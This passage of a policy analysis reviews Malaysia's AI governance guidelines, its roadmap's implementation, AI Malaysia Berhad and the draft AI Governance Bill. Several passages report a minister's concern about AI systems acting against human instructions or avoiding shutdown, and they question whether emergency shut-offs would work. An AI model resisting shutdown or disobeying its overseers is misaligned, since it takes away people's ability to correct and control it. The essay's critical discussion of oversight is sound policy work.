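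The proposed Bill may not fill this gap. According to Rahmat Lim, the Bill's basic types of harm are death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of fundamental liberty and breach of a written law. Fairness is not one of the Bill's five principles. The list of harms is open-ended, but as it stands, a skewed shortlist would clearly count as harm only if it broke another law.

### Safety, general intelligence and generative AI

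On safety, MOSTI asks for systems that are robustly tested and "fail-safe by default", with humans in ultimate control, especially where lives are at stake. It describes three forms of oversight: a person can intervene in every decision, intervene during design and then monitor the system, or oversee its overall activity and decide when to use it. MOSTI doesn't explain which form suits which system.

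It also doesn't explain how to test an emergency shut-off or who should have the authority to use it. Its example of a safety and control tool is OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for researchers, which would not help a hospital decide whether a product is safe to buy.

MOSTI assumes that a shut-off will work when somebody uses it. By October 2026 the government was less confident of this. According to Astro Awani's Malay-language news report *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, Gobind said the Bill would address AI systems that might act against human instructions or avoid being shut down.

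The guidelines are inconsistent about more advanced AI. An early page says that artificial general intelligence, described as machines able to perform many tasks as humans do, should arrive "in the near future", but MOSTI gives no advice on preparing for it. Fourteen pages later, a passage on "alleged catastrophic dangers" warns against inventing such dangers. It argues that "learning" and "intelligence" are metaphors when applied to machines, and that people who forget this may fear hostile superintelligent machines without evidence.

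This argument is weak because a capable system that pursues the wrong goal can do great harm, whether or not its "intelligence" resembles a person's. The drafters promise two further subsections, on machines and technologies and on the dangers associated with AI, but neither appears. They therefore argue against imaginary dangers without giving the promised account of the real ones, though they include a full-page quotation from Stephen Hawking warning that AI could end the human race.

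MOSTI left policy on generative AI, including intellectual property, to "the next version". It acknowledges that training data may contain other people's work without permission, but doesn't say whether developers may use such work or owe anything for it. Under the sample code, companies should protect confidential information and check the terms of third-party data. This helps businesses but does little for a writer or artist whose work is already in a training set.

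No second version seems to have appeared. The government's *AI Governance & Policy* page still lists the guidelines as current and mentions no later edition, and Rahmat Lim was citing the September 2024 text in July 2026. The government has published a *Practical Guide* based on the same seven principles, but it is a companion to the guidelines, not the promised revision.

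## How the two documents were carried out and received

In October 2024 an opposition member of parliament, Ku Abd Rahman Ku Ismail, asked how much of the AI roadmap the government had carried out. The deputy science minister, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, replied that 63% was complete as of the third quarter of that year, according to Bernama's *Malaysia's AI Roadmap 2021-2025 Achieves 63 Pct Completion Milestone* (2024). He said the roadmap had more than 24 action plans and that the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee oversaw them.

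The 63% could mean that 17 of 27 plans were finished, or it could be the plans' average progress. The roadmap has 22 initiatives, so MOSTI must have divided the work differently at some point. Unless MOSTI weighted the plans, a series of workshops would count as much as an investment fund.

Whether 63% completion was on schedule depends on the starting date. By the end of September 2024, 75% of the roadmap's five years had passed, which would put the work well behind. If the period starts at the public launch in August 2022, 63% of the time had passed and the work was on schedule. The later date favors the ministry, which could start work before the launch.

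The figure also does not measure results. Yusof said it was difficult to isolate AI's contribution to the economy because so many industries use it. That is true, but the roadmap team had proposed an annual assessment for this purpose. His answer suggests that MOSTI either had not carried out the assessments or had not obtained a usable estimate from them.

Instead he pointed to the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Malaysia rose from 29th in 2022 to 23rd in 2023, which Yusof attributed to the gradual implementation of AI initiatives. It ranked 24th of 193 countries in the 2024 index, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). Both the rise and the one-place fall are weak evidence of the roadmap's effect, since a country's rank also depends on what other countries do and on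 many things the roadmap didn't cover.

The government does not appear to have published a final figure, so the last known official measurement is the 63% from fifteen months before the plan ended. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), a database entry that Malaysia's national contact point added in April 2026, describes how the roadmap was to be monitored but gives no results. It names the AI Coordination and Implementation Unit as the monitor, whereas Yusof had named the committee. The entry probably summarizes the roadmap's text rather than reports what happened.

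### From a committee to a company

Responsibility for coordinating AI policy moved from MOSTI to the Ministry of Digital, which was the clearest institutional change and was not planned in the roadmap. At the launch of the guidelines in September 2024, the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said the government would set up an AI office that November. The National AI Office opened under the digital ministry on 12 December, according to Harapan Daily's *NAIO*.

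The office had its own funding, which the roadmap's governance strategy never had. Bernama reported that the 2026 budget gave the office RM18.1 million of the ministry's RM1.36 billion.

The office lasted about nineteen months. On 28 July 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent state corporation that took over the office's functions, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026), from the government agency MyDIGITAL, calls the corporation the country's "core execution entity" for AI. Its seven working groups bring together people from companies, universities, government and civil society, according to AI Malaysia's *Read the Full National AI Action Plan 2026*. These are the same four sectors as in the roadmap's quadruple helix.

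The roadmap team had wanted a body that could survive a change of minister, and AI Malaysia, as a corporation, may do so better than an office inside a ministry. But it comes under the digital minister, so it doesn't obviously have more power over other ministries than the team's proposed unit would have had.

### Do organisations use the guidelines?

There is little evidence of whether companies follow the guidelines. In May 2025 Chang said MOSTI had consulted all the relevant industry stakeholders and that they had agreed to comply, according to The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025). The report names no companies and gives no total. Agreeing also committed them to little, because the guidelines set few measurable requirements and no penalties.

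The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners advised in November 2024 that it would be "prudent" to follow the recommendations even though they were not binding. Some companies probably took that advice, at least to have evidence for a regulator after an accident. But there seems to be no public register, audit or survey of users showing how many did.

The government has continued to build on the guidelines. Besides the voluntary code of ethics, OECD's *AI initiatives from Malaysia* lists two other projects from 2026: an online gateway to international AI standards and a voluntary primer for company boards. The new material may mean that organisations found the guidelines hard to apply, as their gaps would suggest, but it doesn't show whether any organisation had tried to apply them.

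### The argument over voluntary guidance

At the launch, Chang called the voluntary guidelines an initial reference for industry and said he hoped parts of them would eventually become law, according to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players*. Asked why the government had not legislated already, he said existing laws were adequate. By May 2025 he was saying the "ultimate goal" was to enforce the guidelines as law, but he had no timeline for it.

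Chang's claim about existing laws is stronger for some harms than for others. In 2025, soon after a senior official at Malaysia's financial crime centre warned that scammers were using AI to devise new frauds, he repeated the claim, saying that the Penal Code and the Communications and Multimedia Act still applied. This is a good answer for scams, because fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. The claim is weaker when a carelessly designed system harms someone, because the harm may be unintended and it may be unclear whether the developer or the user is at fault.

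*Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*, a civil society commentary from CyberPeace, complains that the earlier guidance "just never made anyone legally responsible for anything." That is accurate, and Chang would probably not have disputed it, but he thought a common reference should come first and new laws later.

Azree Nazri, who contributed to the guidelines, thought their main weakness was their limited scope. He told The Star that they were a strong framework but would have less effect if limited to government bodies, since private companies do most AI development. He suggested tax breaks, grants and recognition schemes to persuade companies to adopt them.

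This misdescribes the text. The longest part of the guidelines is for developers and suppliers, and Chang presented the whole document as a reference for industry. Azree may have meant that only government bodies had much reason to comply. If so, he had a point, and his incentives would have helped. Chang later said that industry had agreed to comply, but without names or numbers this is a weak reply.

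Azree also compared the guidelines to an airspace law in a country "without airports and airplanes", because Malaysia had no AI infrastructure of its own. The comparison is misleading because Malaysian banks, employers and hospitals can use foreign AI systems, and their customers, job applicants and patients need protection wherever the developer is. His suggestion that Malaysia study the American idea of regulating models above a certain level of computing power was sounder, though such a threshold would miss a small hiring tool that discriminates.

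Fong Choong Fook, a cybersecurity consultant, was more favourable in the same report. He argued that an early code would let developers absorb ethical habits from the start. He also thought the guidelines were the best the government could do, because AI was changing too quickly for lawmakers to write ethics into law. The pace of change is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a less persuasive one against general duties, such as reporting serious accidents, which need not change whenever the technology does.

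Gobind, the digital minister, argued for caution on economic grounds. "We do not want laws that limit innovation", he told parliament in November 2025, according to The Sun Daily's *AI legislative framework to be presented in June 2026* (2025). Badly written rules can deter small companies, which have fewer lawyers, but years of uncertainty about future rules can also deter investment. Neither Gobind nor his critics estimated which effect is larger.

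### Generative AI and the successor plan

In late 2025 the government circulated a draft of its next plan, the National AI Office's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*. The draft describes the rapid rise of generative AI and the emergence of agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It warns that without an updated roadmap Malaysia could lose skilled workers and foreign investment to its neighbours, which were spending more on talent and computing power.

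MOSTI had presented the roadmap as a living document that it would keep revising, but it does not appear to have published a revised edition in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

The criticism applies mainly to the roadmap's projects, none of which was about general-purpose models, and much less to the governance strategy. Ministries that plan AI projects separately waste money whether they are buying chatbots or stock-control systems, and the seven principles are broad enough to cover both.

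Gobind expected to table the successor plan in December 2025 (Mohd Shaharuddin, 2025, *National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2026-2030 To Be Tabled In December*), but the government launched it with AI Malaysia in July 2026. The delay left Malaysia without a current national AI plan for almost seven months.

AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026*, a fact sheet, describes 28 initiatives. Half are for particular sectors, such as healthcare and manufacturing, and half are for shared needs such as talent, data and governance. The targets are:

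- 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of extra economic growth a year, worth roughly RM13 billion to RM20 billion
- 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs
- a place in the global top 20 for AI readiness by 2028 and in the top 10 by 2030

The upper growth figure matches the roadmap's 1.2 points, this time without the confusing "30%". But the government still needs a way to isolate AI's effect on growth, a task Yusof had called difficult.

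The plan's readiness target is a ranking, so Malaysia could improve a great deal and still miss it if other countries improve faster. Yusof had earlier used a ranking as a substitute for measuring progress. If the target refers to the Oxford Insights index, Malaysia has to climb 14 places from its 2024 position.

### The AI Governance Bill

The most important change since the guidelines is the government's decision to legislate. Gobind told parliament on 24 November 2025 that the drafting of an AI Governance Bill was nearly complete, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). About six months earlier, Chang had said there was no clear timeline.

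The AI Governance Bill was probably not nearly finished when MyDIGITAL issued its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*. MyDIGITAL invited outside organisations to bid by 14 April 2026 for work on the Bill and sought experience in comparing laws across countries. The government may have had a draft that it wanted to rework, but a ministry would not usually put a bill's development out to tender when the bill was almost done.

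The timetable then slipped again. In February 2026 Gobind's ministry expected to table the Bill that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026). By September Gobind expected to table it by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026), and in October The Star gave the date as early 2027. The ministry was still drafting the Bill at the end of October. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have tabled the Bill or published its text.

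Ministers' main argument for the Bill is that it would make people and organisations responsible for AI. The deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, told parliament in January that it would create a statutory duty of care for those who develop and implement AI, with more responsibility for riskier systems, according to Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026). In June Gobind said the Bill would hold people or organisations to account for harm from AI, according to Astro Awani's Malay-language report *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026). This argument directly addresses CyberPeace's complaint about the guidelines.

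The best available guide to the bill's contents is the consultation paper that the National AI Office released on 10 July 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles, in proportion to a system's possible impact. A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system does, a deployer is anyone who puts it to use, and one company can be both.

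"Due regard" may be weaker than a duty of care, because a company could show that it had considered a principle and still have acted carelessly. Its strength will depend largely on the final wording and on whether an injured person can sue.

The five principles overlap with the guidelines' seven but do not replace them one for one.

| Principle in the guidelines | Closest match in the consultation paper | Main difference |
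|---|---|---|
| Fairness | None | The paper mentions fairness only as a reason to manage data well |
| Reliability, safety and control | Safety and security; human dignity | Precautions depend on how foreseeable and severe the harm is |
| Privacy and security | Data governance; safety and security | More attention to the quality and origin of data |
| Inclusiveness | None | No separate principle |
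| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainability becomes part of the principle |
| Accountability | Accountability | Nobody may shift responsibility onto the AI system |
| Human benefit and happiness | Human dignity | Human agency and review take the place of well-being |

Fairness and inclusiveness are hard to define in law, which may be why they were dropped from the list. Their removal still matters because discrimination is among the most common worries about AI in hiring and lending. If the Bill keeps this list, companies will have five principles with legal force and seven voluntary ones. The voluntary code allows for this by taking account of future national principles, according to AI Malaysia's *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)*.

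The paper divides AI systems into three tiers. It would ban systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without such intent would be high-risk, and their developers and deployers would need risk assessments, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Obligations for low-risk systems would be lighter.

Intent is a questionable basis for deciding what to ban. A very dangerous system would still be legal if its makers meant well and met the requirements for high-risk systems. The guidelines reproduce European categories in which some uses are unacceptable whatever the intention. A biased hiring tool that broke no existing law could also be classed as low-risk.

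The intent test also does little to address Gobind's concern about systems that avoid being switched off. Astro Awani reported that he cited findings by the American AI company Anthropic to support this concern. The developer of such a system probably intends no harm, so the ban would not apply. Protection would then depend on testing and oversight, and therefore on the technical ability of the new AI Safety Institute.

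The Bill would exempt systems used solely for national defence or security, as well as an individual's personal use. Gobind has promoted it as a way to curb deepfakes by adding a preventive layer to existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). The personal-use exemption might cover someone who makes a deepfake at home, although the company that supplied the tool would still have duties and other laws could still apply to the person.

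A central authority would set the framework, investigate incidents and enforce the rules, and it could delegate powers to sector regulators. It would be a large improvement on the guidelines' proposed advisory body, whose powers were unclear. Developers and deployers would have to report incidents, possibly including near misses. Near-miss reports would be especially useful because the authority could see where systems are failing before anyone gets hurt.

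Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), a consultancy's note from July, warned that compliance could be onerous and that the Bill could apply to foreign AI companies, cloud services and data centres. The firm advises companies on technology policy and has an interest in their taking the Bill seriously, but it is right about the scope, because the paper covers any system used by a deployer established in Malaysia, wherever the computers are.

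That breadth is justified because without it, a Malaysian employer could avoid the rules by choosing a tool hosted in Singapore. The paper also offers smaller companies a sandbox, a supervised setting where they can test AI without meeting all the requirements at once.

The complaint about speed is harder to answer, because the consultation lasted three weeks, a very short time for a law that would cover almost every industry. CyberPeace called the plan to finish within the year aggressive. The delay to 2027 gives the ministry more time, but it would be more useful if the public could also comment on the law's text.

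Ministers have been adding to what they expect the Bill to do. The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026) reported in October that developers of chatbots for children would have to assess risks regularly and filter harmful content. In November, according to Xinhua, Gobind told parliament that the government was also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk uses. He gave the example of AI companions on which children could become emotionally dependent, and said the health and women's ministries would help with mental health and social protection.
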